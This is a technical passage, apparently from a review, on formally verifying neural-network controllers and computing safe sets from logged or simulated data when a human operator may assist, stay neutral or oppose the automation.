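This network applies braking of 1.5 at speeds above 1.5 and brakes more gently at lower speeds. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, bounds each neuron separately. For speeds between 2 and 3, it bounds the first neuron's output between 2 and 3 and the second's between 0.5 and 1.5. The braking is the difference between the two outputs, so the method bounds it between 0.5 and 2.5, although it is actually 1.5 throughout this range. The bounds are loose because the calculation includes cases where the first neuron receives a speed of 2 while the second receives a speed of 3.

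Linear bounds avoid much of this. The method encloses each operation between linear functions of its input, combines these through the whole network, and only then inserts the range of inputs (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*). Here both neurons are active, so the braking is x2 − (x2 − 1.5), and the speed cancels. Between speeds of 1 and 2, the second neuron may be on or off, so no single line matches its output exactly. With zero as the lower bound on that output, the method bounds the braking between 1 and 2, although the braking never exceeds 1.5. Several of the tools below include CROWN, a widely used algorithm of this type.

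Any overestimate in one step enlarges the starting set for the next. With interval arithmetic and a control period of 0.1, a speed range of 2 to 3 becomes 1.75 to 2.95 after one step and 1.48 to 2.92 after two. The computed range widens by a fifth at each step, although the true range keeps its width of 1.

The dynamics add slack of their own. Many tools use *Taylor models*, which Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*. A Taylor model expresses each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the error. The polynomials preserve the connection between, say, position and speed, which separate intervals would lose. But when a tool multiplies two models with polynomial ranges B₁ and B₂ and error intervals I₁ and I₂, the new error interval is

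B₁I₂ + B₂I₁ + I₁I₂

before any further approximation. Over many steps and complicated functions, these intervals can come to dominate the result.

Wide sets make the approximation harder, because a Taylor polynomial is accurate near one point but the calculation needs accuracy across the whole set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, illustrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. A Taylor polynomial of degree 10, with its guaranteed error bound, gives a range 30 million times too wide, and higher degrees widen it further. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval at once, give a range 1.3 times the true width at the same degree. This matters for neural controllers whose smooth units switch sharply between two modes, because a Taylor polynomial can cover only narrower sets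 as the switch gets sharper.

For all these methods, a step has the form

R(k+1) = q(R(k)) ⊕ E(k)

where R(k) is the computed set at step k, q is the simplified system, E(k) contains every error the simplification can cause, and ⊕ adds each point of one set to each point of the other. If R(k) contains all the states the system can reach by step k, then R(k+1) contains all those it can reach one step later. By induction, the sets never miss a reachable state. If they stay inside the constraint set, the system is safe for as long as the calculation runs. If they do not, the result is "unknown", which Xie and Alanwar stress carries no information, since the cause may be a dangerous policy or loose bounds. To prove a policy unsafe, a tool must find an actual trajectory that fails.

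In the third step, the tool treats the operator's input as uncertain. If the double integrator's operator can apply an acceleration of up to 2 in either direction, the tool adds 0.2 to each end of the speed range in every period of 0.1. The operator can actually produce these speeds, but the wider range also loosens the bounds on the network in the next step. A proof that covers the whole range of inputs certifies the system against an opposing operator, and setting the range to zero gives the neutral case.

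Forward propagation cannot handle the case where the operator assists in the same way, because its reachable sets contain the results of all inputs, helpful or not. An engineer can specify a rule for the operator's help and treat it as a second fixed policy. For linear systems, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) also presents a backward method that keeps control inputs and disturbances as competing choices without using a grid.

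### What current tools can verify

The best overview comes from an annual exercise in which research groups run their tools on the same problems and hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 problems. All the problems come with equations for the dynamics. Five results show the range:

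| Problem and time covered | State variables | Network (layers × neurons) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 6 | 5 × 20 | Verified by all four in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot navigation, 6 s, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | Verified by CORA in 412 s and CROWN-Reach in 135 s, not by JuliaReach |
| Robot navigation, 6 s, training on sets | 4 | 2 × 64 | Verified by all four in 2.3 to 33 s |
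| Quadrotor, 5 s | 12 | 3 × 64 | Verified by CORA in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min, unknown for JuliaReach |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | 4 | 2 × 256 | Unknown for both tools that report a result |

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, twice as many as a grid can handle. But the result covers only five seconds from one starting box, whereas a value function covers every state on the grid. CROWN-Reach had to divide that box into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only from a box a hundredth as wide in each direction. The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

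The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to verify. The docking problem has four, and simulations of it look stable, yet CORA's computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, a nonlinear limit on speed that depends on distance. A pole-balancing problem, also with four variables, is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds takes 500 steps. CORA verified it only when the starting box was shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each direction.

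In the navigation problem, the training method affected running time more than the choice of tool did. One controller was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other with a procedure that updated the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second.

The exercise used the same 12 problems in 2025 as in 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the five tools that took part in 2025. The four that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems as before, though JuliaReach cut the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Both years' results depended on how the tools modelled the controller. In 2026, three tools verified the single pendulum with a controller that updates at fixed intervals, while immrax, which assumes continuous updates,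 found a violation.

One of the 12 problems includes a human. Every second, a set of nine small networks issues a pilot an advisory such as "do not descend", and the pilot chooses from a short list of accelerations that comply with it. The aircraft must stay at least 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses. Tools that cannot cover all the choices efficiently may assume that the pilot always picks the middle one, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

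The intruder starts about 130 feet below the pilot's aircraft. When the pilot's aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both verify the system if the pilot chooses the middle acceleration and find a violation if the pilot chooses the worst one. The networks are the same, so the result depends only on the assumption about the pilot. At 19.5 feet per second the system is safe under both rules, and at 25.5 it fails under both. Even the stricter rule is a weaker assumption than an opposing operator, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest now also changes the later advisories and may not be the worst over ten seconds. The model also excludes pilots who override an advisory.

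### Controllers that see the state imperfectly

Most of these problems give the network the exact state, but a real controller has to estimate it from cameras and other sensors. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, include the estimation error in the Hamiltonian. In their framework, RoVer-CoRe, the policy receives x + e, where e is an error within known bounds:

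H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d)

For a simple controller, they calculate this minimum exactly. For a neural network, they use a network verifier to find a box containing every output the policy could give at x under any permitted error, and take the minimum over that box. The box may include outputs the policy never gives, but these can only lower H, which makes the result more cautious. The existence calculation maximised over the automation's input, whereas this one takes the worst case over the inputs the policy might give, so uncertainty about the input counts against safety.

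Lin and colleagues first consider an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a formula uses these estimates to steer it along the centreline. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres to either side. On a grid of 101 points in each of three dimensions, each value function took at most two seconds to compute. The aircraft's starting state was safe for error bounds that covered up to 99.68 per cent of the errors in a test set. At 99.7 per cent the original controller was unsafe, but Lin and colleagues used the value function to find other steering gains that were safe. The guarantee depends on the test images, which came from a flight simulator. It does not cover larger errors, which could still occur on a real runway.

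The second case is a lunar rover that estimates its position less and less accurately while its headlights are off. Lin and colleagues compared a conventional planner with a network trained to imitate it. Computing the bounds took about 30 minutes on a grid of 100 million points, and the value function took another 20 seconds. The network's unsafe region was consistently larger than the planner's, partly because the network imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds were loose. Running 10,000 random simulations of the planner from each state missed many unsafe states that the calculation found.

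They then computed how long the rover could drive in the dark from each state before entering the unsafe region for lights-on driving. The rover switches its lights on only when that time runs out. The time limit on a complete override is computed the same way, with the operator in place of darkness. Neither case includes a human at the controls, but the Hamiltonian already contains d, so an operator's input could replace d wherever the state has few enough dimensions to compute on a grid.

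Estornell and colleagues work out how each object in a scene moves as the state changes and bound every pixel accordingly, without relying on measured estimation errors. They then carry these bounds through the network and the dynamics. This gives guaranteed bounds for control tasks with simple rendered images, such as a swinging two-link arm. Applying the method to a camera on a real road would require a comparable model of everything the camera might see.

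### Repairing a policy that fails verification

When a policy fails verification, changing its last action before the failure is often too late. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that traces a failure back to a point where another action would still have prevented it.

ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and apply one action in each. It moves sets of states forward as before. When a set is about to enter the unsafe region, ReachECO looks for a different action that leads to safety. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that ensures safety for one more step. This search has the pattern "there is an action such that, for every resulting set, there is an action", so it returns to the existence question for the states where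 the policy fails. ReachECO also records regions from which no action can prevent a failure. Finally, a solver picks one action per cell so that all the requirements are met together and the new policy stays close to the original.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller that ReachECO returns is safe for the stated horizon, and that the search always ends, though the result may be "unknown". If the computed sets stop growing, so that each new set lies inside the previous one, the guarantee has no time limit.

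One test of ReachECO used a car following another at constant speed, with starting states that covered about 96 per cent of the region where braking can still prevent a collision. All five trained controllers failed at first, and ReachECO repaired them all, with a safety guarantee that has no time limit. It took 2 seconds when it was given the exact boundary of the unavoidable collisions, and 19 seconds when it was given only the definition of a collision and tried full braking as the alternative. Most of the changes were near that boundary, and the controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In a docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers, changing less than 0.001 per cent of the cells in the one that had failed most often. This task comes from the exercise in which the docking problem remained unsolved, but it used a different type of controller.

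The weak double-integrator policy would need a similar repair. If it braked at 3 instead of 1.5 on the boundary of the 86 per cent set and were otherwise unchanged, that whole set would be safe with a neutral operator. Full braking on the boundary of the 60 per cent set would also make that set safe against an operator limited to 2. Kresse and colleagues did not include an operator in their tests. If they added one, the predicted sets would have to cover everything the operator could do after each action, which would make the sets larger and the search harder. They also tested only systems with few dimensions, and they name higher-dimensional systems as the main challenge.

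### An override into states the policy never met

An operator who takes over can bring the vehicle to states that were absent from the policy's training. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list poor performance outside the training conditions among the well-known weaknesses of learned policies. A second small network shows how this can go unnoticed. Let its braking be

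b = ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − 1.5) − ReLU(x2 − 2)

The second network is identical to the first up to a speed of 2, so no test at those speeds can tell them apart. Above 2 its braking weakens, reaching zero at 3.5.

Now the operator takes complete control of a vehicle at rest at position −3, accelerates at 3, and releases control just short of mid-track, at speed 3.5. The first network stops the vehicle at about position 3.9. The second lets it coast, and 1.7 time units after the release it passes the limit, although full braking would have stopped it within 2.04 units of distance.

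A verifier can find this fault without training data. Over speeds from 2 to 4, linear bounds give the second network's braking as −0.5 to 1.5, which shows that the network can command acceleration. The calculation must include those speeds, so the engineer can first compute every state that the operator could reach during an override of length T, then use all of them as starting states for the policy.

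This quickly produces sets far larger than those in the published results. The cruise-control proofs start from car speeds between 30 and 30.2 metres per second. A driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² crosses that range in a tenth of a second. After that, the proof applies only if the new state lies in a set computed for a later moment. The double integrator's operator can produce any speed up to 3 in either direction within one time unit. Splitting such a range into small boxes works in two dimensions, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables that the override affects.

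Simulating the policy without an operator is not enough to show that it is safe when a person can override it. In Kresse and colleagues' third task, a car driving to a goal past an obstacle, the original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a failure. But verification found a possible violation after three steps, and ReachECO made the controller certifiable in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the danger there was real or came from loose bounds. If a person can override the controller, the rarity of these states in simulation does not make the car safe, because the driver may steer into them.

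### A policy retrained on overrides

Engineers may treat overrides as corrections and retrain the policy π to copy the operator. The new policy π′ may well be better on average, but the certificate covers only π. Since π(x) appears in the Hamiltonian, any change to the weights can change the safe set. Overrides are also uncertain evidence of what safety requires. In McPherson and colleagues' experiment, most interventions came when the vehicle could still have avoided the obstacle by itself.

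Retraining can change a policy's behaviour in states far from those that prompted the retraining. Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with a loop that verified the car-following controller, retrained it on the failures and verified it again. Both methods had the exact boundary of the states where a collision is unavoidable. The loop eventually produced certified controllers, but it changed about 97 per cent of the original behaviour, compared with 8 per cent for ReachECO. A third method continued reinforcement learning for 200,000 steps, given only the definition of a collision. None of its controllers was safe in every test, and some lost much of their reward. These experiments used computed failures rather than human overrides, but training on overrides would change shared weights in the same way.

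The old value function can still save work. The old safe set remains safe under π′ if, at every point on its boundary,

∇V_π · f(x, π′(x), d) ≥ 0 for every permitted d

where V_π has a gradient, with a corresponding condition at its creases. For the weak policy with a neutral operator, this means that the retrained policy must still brake at 1.5 or more along the boundary. It may do anything inside. If retraining reduces the braking to 1.2 everywhere, the condition fails. A vehicle in mid-track at the old limit of 3.87 then crosses the end of the track at a speed of 1.7, and the safe share falls from 72 to 65 per cent. Bounds on the new network's output along the boundary are enough for this check, so the engineer doesn't have to solve the equation again. If the check fails, the new policy may still have a safe set of its own, but finding it takes a new calculation.

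Even a local patch requires some new verification, because changing the controller's actions changes the states that follow. After each repair, ReachECO resumes its calculation from the earliest step the change affects. For a policy that engineers retrain weekly, a certified backup controller may be more practical, since its certificate does not depend on the policy's weights.

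## Dynamics without closed-form equations

Every calculation so far has used a formula for the dynamics. For an aircraft with unusual aerodynamics or a robot that handles soft objects, engineers may have only a log of the system's behavior or a simulator whose equations they cannot see. They cannot directly evaluate the Hamiltonian for such black-box dynamics.

Data alone cannot replace closed-form equations. Suppose a log of the double integrator agrees perfectly with the formula used so far, in which the automation brakes at up to 3. The log is finite, so it leaves some strip of positions without a single sample, say from 1.20 to 1.21. A second system that behaves identically everywhere else but pushes the vehicle forward inside the strip with an acceleration of 5,000 would fit the log equally well. In the first system, a vehicle at position 1 with speed 2 can stop within 0.67 units. In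 the second, it reaches the strip before it can stop and leaves it at a speed above 10, twice the limit of the constraint set. A longer log makes the strip narrower, but a stronger push could still produce the same exit speed. The same applies to a simulator, which engineers can run only a finite number of times. To certify anything, engineers must add an assumption that rules out the second system, and the methods differ mainly in which assumption they add.

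### A limit on how sharply the dynamics can change

The mildest assumption is that nearby states behave similarly. A *Lipschitz constant* L makes this exact:

‖f(x, u) − f(x′, u)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The push in the strip would need an L of about a million, so any realistic constant excludes it.

Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, use such a constant to turn a log into a lower bound on the Hamiltonian. Sample i of the log records a state xᵢ, the automation's input uᵢ and the resulting rate of change vᵢ. At another state x, the same input would produce a rate of change within L‖x − xᵢ‖ of vᵢ. The automation is free to apply uᵢ at x, so the true maximum over its inputs is at least as high as the worst case in that range. The best sample gives the tightest bound:

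Ĥ(x, ∇V) = max over i of [ ∇V · vᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ‖∇V‖ ]

Solving the reachability equation with Ĥ in place of H gives a value function that is nowhere higher than the true one, because lowering the Hamiltonian never raises the solution. The states where this function is at least zero therefore form an inner approximation of the safe set. Choi and colleagues prove this with an imaginary game in which one player picks a recorded rate of change and an opponent adds the worst error that L permits. The real system's behavior is one of the outcomes the opponent could have chosen, so the true value is at least as high as the game's value. The calculation also gives a controller that applies the recorded input attaining the maximum.

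The double integrator without an operator has L = 1. A full-braking sample 0.5 away from a state guarantees braking of 2.5 there instead of 3, and a sample 3 away guarantees none. A regular grid that puts a full-braking sample within 0.5 of every state needs 225 points. With six state variables of the same range, it would need 244 million points.

More detailed knowledge can replace most of that data. Choi and colleagues also let the engineer set a separate limit on how strongly each state variable affects each rate of change, and keep any part of the dynamics that is already known. In the double integrator, the rate of change of position is the speed, and the state does not affect the acceleration. Given those two facts, one sample at full braking and one at full acceleration are enough to reproduce the Hamiltonian exactly.

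The main test is a simulated tiltrotor, the XV-15, which takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to cruise. The state is airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt, and the aircraft must keep its flight path within 15° of level and stay above a minimum speed. The first flights start in a small region where a known backup controller keeps the aircraft safe. Each new batch starts near the edge of the current safe set and applies partly random inputs, and a safety controller takes over whenever the value function nears zero. The program then recomputes the set with the new data. After 20 rounds, the set covered 51.6 per cent of the true safe set, and no flight had left the safe region. Each round took about 40 minutes on a graphics card. Only 4,294 of some 43,000 samples affected the final result, so the program could discard the rest.

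These results assume exact measurements, including of rates of change, which sensors rarely provide. Bajelani, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation under Measurement Noise*, estimate the rate from two successive states instead. If the measured state can be wrong by up to σ, the rate never exceeds M and the sampling interval is T, the error in the estimated rate is at most about

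½LMT + 2σ/T

A long interval averages out variation in the rate of change, while a short one magnifies the measurement noise. The best interval still leaves an error of 2√(LMσ). In the double integrator, where M is 5.8, measurement errors of 0.01 reduce the guaranteed braking by about 0.5. Halving that loss requires a sensor four times as accurate. Collecting more data does not reduce it, because the error affects every sample.

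The weak point is the constant. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) makes the same assumption to compute safe sets for discrete-time systems, and cites many methods for estimating the constant from data. Choi and colleagues also took their tiltrotor constants from flight data. But the slope between two samples can never exceed the true constant, so the steepest slope in an exact log is only a lower bound on it. The log has no samples from the strip, so this estimate would not account for the push there.

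An engineer can add a margin to the constants, but the resulting controller performs worse. In *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control*, Strong, Surya and colleagues (2026) extended the method from safety to minimising a running cost. Doubling the correct constants raised the controllers' running cost by 4 to 34 per cent, and quadrupling them raised it by 10 to 61 per cent. The researchers did not test constants that were too low, which break the guarantee.

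### Known equations with unknown parameters

An engineer often knows the form of the equations but not the numbers in them, such as a vehicle's mass or the strength of its thrusters. Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, published in November 2026, use that knowledge in place of a Lipschitz constant. They write the dynamics as

f(x, u) = Θᵀφ(x, u)

where φ is a list of known functions, called features, and Θ is a table of unknown parameters. The engineer begins with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before any data arrive. Noisy samples narrow this to a new Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance Σ.

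For a given state, input and gradient, the product ∇V · f is a weighted sum of the unknown parameters. Let a be the list of weights. The method replaces the product with the lower bound

mᵀa − β‖Σ^½ a‖

and maximises this over the automation's inputs. The first term is the best estimate, and the second subtracts β standard deviations. The factor β sets the size of an ellipsoid around m that contains the true parameters with probability 1 − δ. If it does contain them, the bound holds for every possible a, and so for all states, inputs and gradients at once. Liu and colleagues prove that their Hamiltonian then stays below the true one everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the computed safe set lies inside the true safe set with the same probability.

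Suppose, for example, that the double integrator's brakes deliver an unknown multiple of the commanded braking, and that the multiple estimated from the log is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For δ = 0.1 and a single parameter, β is 1.64. The guaranteed braking is then 2.75 at every state, however far the state is from the data, and the certified share of the constraint set falls only from 86 to 85 per cent.

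In the first test, a system with two state variables and six unknown parameters had to avoid a disk for six seconds. A single trajectory of 20 noisy samples was enough to compute safe sets inside the true ones. A baseline that treated the mean m as exact, with β = 0, marked some unsafe states as safe. This shows why the uncertainty term is needed, but the test does not check the probability, because Liu and colleagues used true parameters inside the ellipsoid, where the theorem already guarantees the result.

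The second test was a lunar lander with six state variables and three unknown ratios of thrust to mass or inertia. The data consisted of five trajectories of 20 samples. Liu and colleagues approximated the value function with a neural network because a grid is impractical in six dimensions. Of 1,000 simulated landers that started in the computed safe set, 981 stayed within their limits for four seconds. When the network was given the true Hamiltonian, only 946 did. The failures with exact dynamics must come from the network or from the simulation's time steps, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's guarantee does not extend to a neural value function. They also centred the prior on the true ratios, which an engineer with a real lander could not do.

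Both tests used δ = 0.1, which is far too high for a vehicle that carries people. It means there is a 10 per cent probability that the parameters lie outside the ellipsoid, in which case the certificate may be wrong on every trip, not just one in ten. With six parameters, reducing δ to one in a million raises β only from 3.3 to 6.2. But a guarantee at that level also requires the same confidence that the prior and the features are right, which the data cannot provide.

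### Letting a Gaussian process stand in for the equations

If the form of the equations is unknown too, the engineer can put a prior on the whole function f. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel determines how strongly the values at neighbouring points resemble each other. Once it has been fitted to a log, it gives an estimate μ of the rate of change for each state and input, together with a covariance S that is small near the samples and grows away from them. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, also from November 2026, use these to define

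Ĥ(x, ∇V) = max over u of [ ∇V · μ(x, u) − β√(∇Vᵀ S(x, u) ∇V) ]

For a permitted error probability Δ, a formula gives a value of β that covers all states and inputs at once. Drawing random functions from the fitted process instead gives a smaller β, but its guarantee covers only the grid points that the solver uses.

In one test, they drew the true dynamics from the prior and took 100 exact samples. With Δ = 0.1, the formula recovered 63.0 per cent of the true safe set and the sampled value recovered 74.6 per cent. Choi and colleagues' Lipschitz method recovered 51.3 per cent, although it used a constant calculated from the true dynamics. The difference was much larger for a system of random polynomials with 50 samples, where the Lipschitz method recovered 11.4 per cent and the Gaussian process 92.4 per cent. This is because the Lipschitz method's single constant has to allow for the steepest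 change anywhere, whereas the Gaussian process adjusts its uncertainty to the data.

The 92.4 per cent figure came from a kernel that assumes very smooth functions. A kernel that allows rougher functions gave 57.0 per cent. Both certified sets lay inside the true set, but someone who did not know the true dynamics could not check this and might simply choose the kernel that certifies more. The theorem also assumes that the kernel is correct, which it was not in the polynomial test. It also requires β to be calibrated on all 100 million grid combinations, and Oh, Kim and colleagues used 10,000. The result is encouraging evidence about one system, but the stated probability therefore does not formally apply to it.

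Gaussian processes entered reachability analysis earlier, as a way of correcting an approximate model. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, assumes that

dx/dt = f₀(x, u) + w

where f₀ is the approximate model and w is everything it leaves out, such as drag. A Gaussian process learns bounds on w from the observed errors of the model, and the reachability calculation treats w as an opponent that may take any value within those bounds. Wide bounds make the vehicle hesitant, and observations allow the engineer to tighten them. The resulting controller is safe as long as the real system lies within the model and the assumed errors.

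Kim and colleagues point out that this approach needs an initial model and lets the error depend only on the state. If the double integrator's brakes deliver 90 per cent of what the model predicts, the error is 0.3 under full braking and zero when coasting. A bound that ignores the input has to allow for 0.3 in both cases. The same problem arises if the model is wrong about the effect of the operator's pedals, because its error then grows with the operator's input.

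### Working from a simulator

An engineer can start a simulator in any state and apply any input, which is not possible with a log. Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, run the simulator for a very short time step, divide the change in the state by the length of the step, and take the dot product with ∇V. They repeat this for many inputs and keep the highest value as an estimate of the Hamiltonian. A neural network trained on such estimates then supplies the Hamiltonian to a standard solver.

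If the inputs enter the dynamics linearly and each has its own fixed range, the maximum lies at a corner of the box of permitted inputs. With two inputs, the engineer therefore needs only four simulator runs per state and no network. On one such system, a bicycle model, checking only the corners reproduced the exact value function almost perfectly. For other systems, the best input may lie inside the box, but the result is still conservative because leaving out some of the automation's options can't raise the maximum.

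That caution can greatly enlarge the region classed as unsafe. In a simulated car whose tyres slide under full braking and steering together, the corner method classed 10.3 per cent of the state space as unsafe, compared with 4.3 per cent for the network. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 34.0 and 8.4 per cent. Chilakamarri and colleagues obtained these regions by correcting the computed value functions with a sampling-based test, which ensures that at most 0.1 per cent of the states classed as safe lead to a failure in simulation. The correction was larger for the corner method, which suggests that errors in the neural value function affected it more. The test does not account for differences between the simulator and a real robot.

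The methods therefore exchange one kind of assumption for another:

| Method | What the engineer must assume | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | A valid Lipschitz constant and exact measurements | Every state in the computed set |
| Bajelani and colleagues | A valid constant and bounds on noise and disturbances | Every state in the computed set, for every disturbance within the bounds |
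| Liu and colleagues | The right features, prior and noise model | The whole set, with probability 1 − δ |
| Oh, Kim and colleagues | The right kernel and exact measurements | The whole set, with probability 1 − Δ |
| Akametalu | A model whose errors stay within the learned bounds | Every state in the computed set, while the bounds hold |
| Chilakamarri and colleagues | A simulator that matches the vehicle | All but a small fraction of the set, at a chosen confidence level |

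Most of these guarantees apply to the best controller that the method can find. To certify a learned policy π, the engineer can record the vehicle while the policy drives it. The formula with the Lipschitz constant still applies, but the constant must cover the policy as well as the vehicle. If a network switches from no braking to full braking over a speed range of 0.01, its slope is 300, and a sample taken at full braking guarantees nothing about states more than about 0.01 away. Samples recorded before the policy is retrained can still be useful. Strong and colleagues add a second constant that limits how much the rate of change can vary with the input, so a sample taken under one input gives a bound for any other, including whatever the retrained policy chooses.

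### What each assumption about the operator requires

Bajelani and colleagues include an opponent in their bound, as does Akametalu. The theorems of Choi, Liu, Oh, Kim and their colleagues have only one player, the automation. The following extension to a human operator is derived from their results and is not a published theorem.

An old log can mislead if a person shared the controls when it was recorded. Suppose the double integrator's log includes a moment when the automation braked at 3 and the operator added 2, for a recorded deceleration of 5. If the engineer enters this sample in Choi and colleagues' formula and lists only the automation's input, the calculation assumes that the automation can brake at 5 on its own at any time. It would certify a vehicle at position 4 with speed 3, which has 1 unit of distance in which to stop. Braking at 5 takes 0.9 units, but the automation alone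 needs 1.5. The log must therefore record the operator's input d alongside u, and the calculation must treat the two differently.

With an *assisting* operator, u and d serve the same purpose, so the engineer can join them into one longer input, and every one-player theorem applies unchanged. The calculation may then use the sample with a deceleration of 5, because the engineer assumes the operator will provide that help again.

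Modeling a *neutral* operator requires knowing the dynamics when the operator input d is 0. Samples without operator input show these dynamics directly. Other samples can help if the engineer knows how strongly d affects the motion, either from a Lipschitz constant for d or from the features.

An *opposing* operator is harder to deal with, because the automation needs one input that works against every d. Write h(x, u, d) for ∇V · f(x, u, d), and ĥ for the lower bound that Liu and colleagues' method gives when the features include d. If the true parameters lie in the ellipsoid, then ĥ ≤ h for all states, gradients and inputs simultaneously. Taking the minimum over d on both sides preserves this order, and so does taking the maximum over u afterwards:

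max over u of min over d of ĥ ≤ max over u of min over d of h = H

The probability is still 1 − δ, because the whole argument depends on the same event. Liu and colleagues' theorem takes the maximum over u only, but the lemma behind it covers every list of weights a, including lists that depend on d. The remaining step, from Hamiltonians to value functions, does not depend on the number of players, as Platzer's comparison result for games confirms.

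The minimum is easy to find if the features are linear in d, apart from a constant term. The best estimate then has the same form, and the uncertainty term subtracts a convex function, so ĥ is concave in d and has its minimum over a box at a corner. For an operator with one pedal, the program needs to check only full braking and full acceleration. For an operator with three controls, it needs to check eight combinations. The calculation should keep the operator's choice last because the uncertainty term mixes the two inputs, so ĥ can violate Isaacs' condition even when the true dynamics satisfy it.

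If d enters in some other way, checking only the corners may miss the opposing operator's most harmful input and class an unsafe state as safe. Missing one of the automation's inputs makes the result more cautious. In a car whose tyres slide under full braking and steering, the operator's most harmful input could well be a moderate one. Trying random operator inputs in a simulator and keeping the lowest value has the same problem.

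Kim and colleagues' bound still holds by the same argument if the Gaussian process covers u and d together and β comes from the formula for all inputs. The smaller, grid-based β does not cover operator inputs that fall between grid points. The process is generally not a simple function of d either, so the program would have to search the operator's whole range of inputs and add a margin for the gaps between the points it checks.

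### Whether logs contain enough operator input

How much operator input a log must contain depends on which assumption the engineer has made. Consider the double integrator with two unknown multipliers, one for the automation's brakes and one for the operator's pedals. The log puts both at 1, and the standard deviation for the brakes is 0.05. For the pedals it is also 0.05 if the operator used them enough, and 0.5 if the operator hardly touched them. With δ = 0.1, the extension above gives these shares of the constraint set:

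| Operator | Exact dynamics | Pedals well recorded | Pedals hardly recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing, up to 2 | 60% | 47% | 0% |
| Neutral | 86% | 84% | 84% |
| Assisting, up to 3 | 93% | 92% | 86% |

A log with little operator input is adequate for the neutral case but useless for an opposing operator. It also removes most of the benefit of assistance, because the pedals' effect is too uncertain to rely on in the calculation.

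This gap is easy to close when the form of the equations is known. If the measured acceleration has a standard error of 0.1, a single push of 2 reduces the pedals' standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05. Pushes of 0.1 would need about 400 samples to do the same. The push can be in either direction and at low speed in mid-track, far from danger. It must not always coincide with the same action by the automation, or the two effects will be indistinguishable in the log.

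A Lipschitz constant gives no such freedom, because each sample is informative only about similar states and inputs. If the log includes the operator's input, a sample with d = 0 can still cover an opposing input of 2, but the guaranteed braking is reduced by 2 times the constant for d. In the double integrator the true constant is 1, so full braking of 3 leaves a guaranteed 1, which is correct. If the engineer cautiously assumes a constant of 2, no braking is guaranteed. The engineer would then need samples with real opposing input from states close to the boundary of the safe set.

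When the log omits the operator's input, Bajelani and colleagues have to allow for a hidden disturbance that was at one extreme during the recording and is at the other now. If the operator can change the acceleration by at most 2 in either direction, this means subtracting 4 from any recorded deceleration. Full braking recorded while the operator did nothing gives a deceleration of 3, so no deceleration is guaranteed. Full braking recorded while the operator also braked at 2 gives 5, which leaves the correct guarantee of 1. Their theorem therefore requires the log to contain, near every state, the automation's best input together with the most *helpful* disturbance, and data recorded while the operator opposed the automation contribute nothing to the bound.

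Ordinary driving is unlikely to satisfy any of these conditions, because skilled operators seldom oppose the automation and stay away from the limits. In a small control problem without an operator, Strong and colleagues' method came within 2 per cent of the lowest possible cost after 75 samples with random states and inputs, but needed about 5,000 samples from trajectories of the optimal controller to get that close. A fleet could therefore accumulate years of good driving and still lack the samples needed for a certificate against an opposing operator.

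Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest a safer way to collect them. Their exploration inputs can be arbitrary because the safety controller takes over near the boundary, so a test driver who deliberately fights the automation could provide those inputs. But the safety controller must be able to overrule the driver, so this method cannot cover states in which a real override would be complete.

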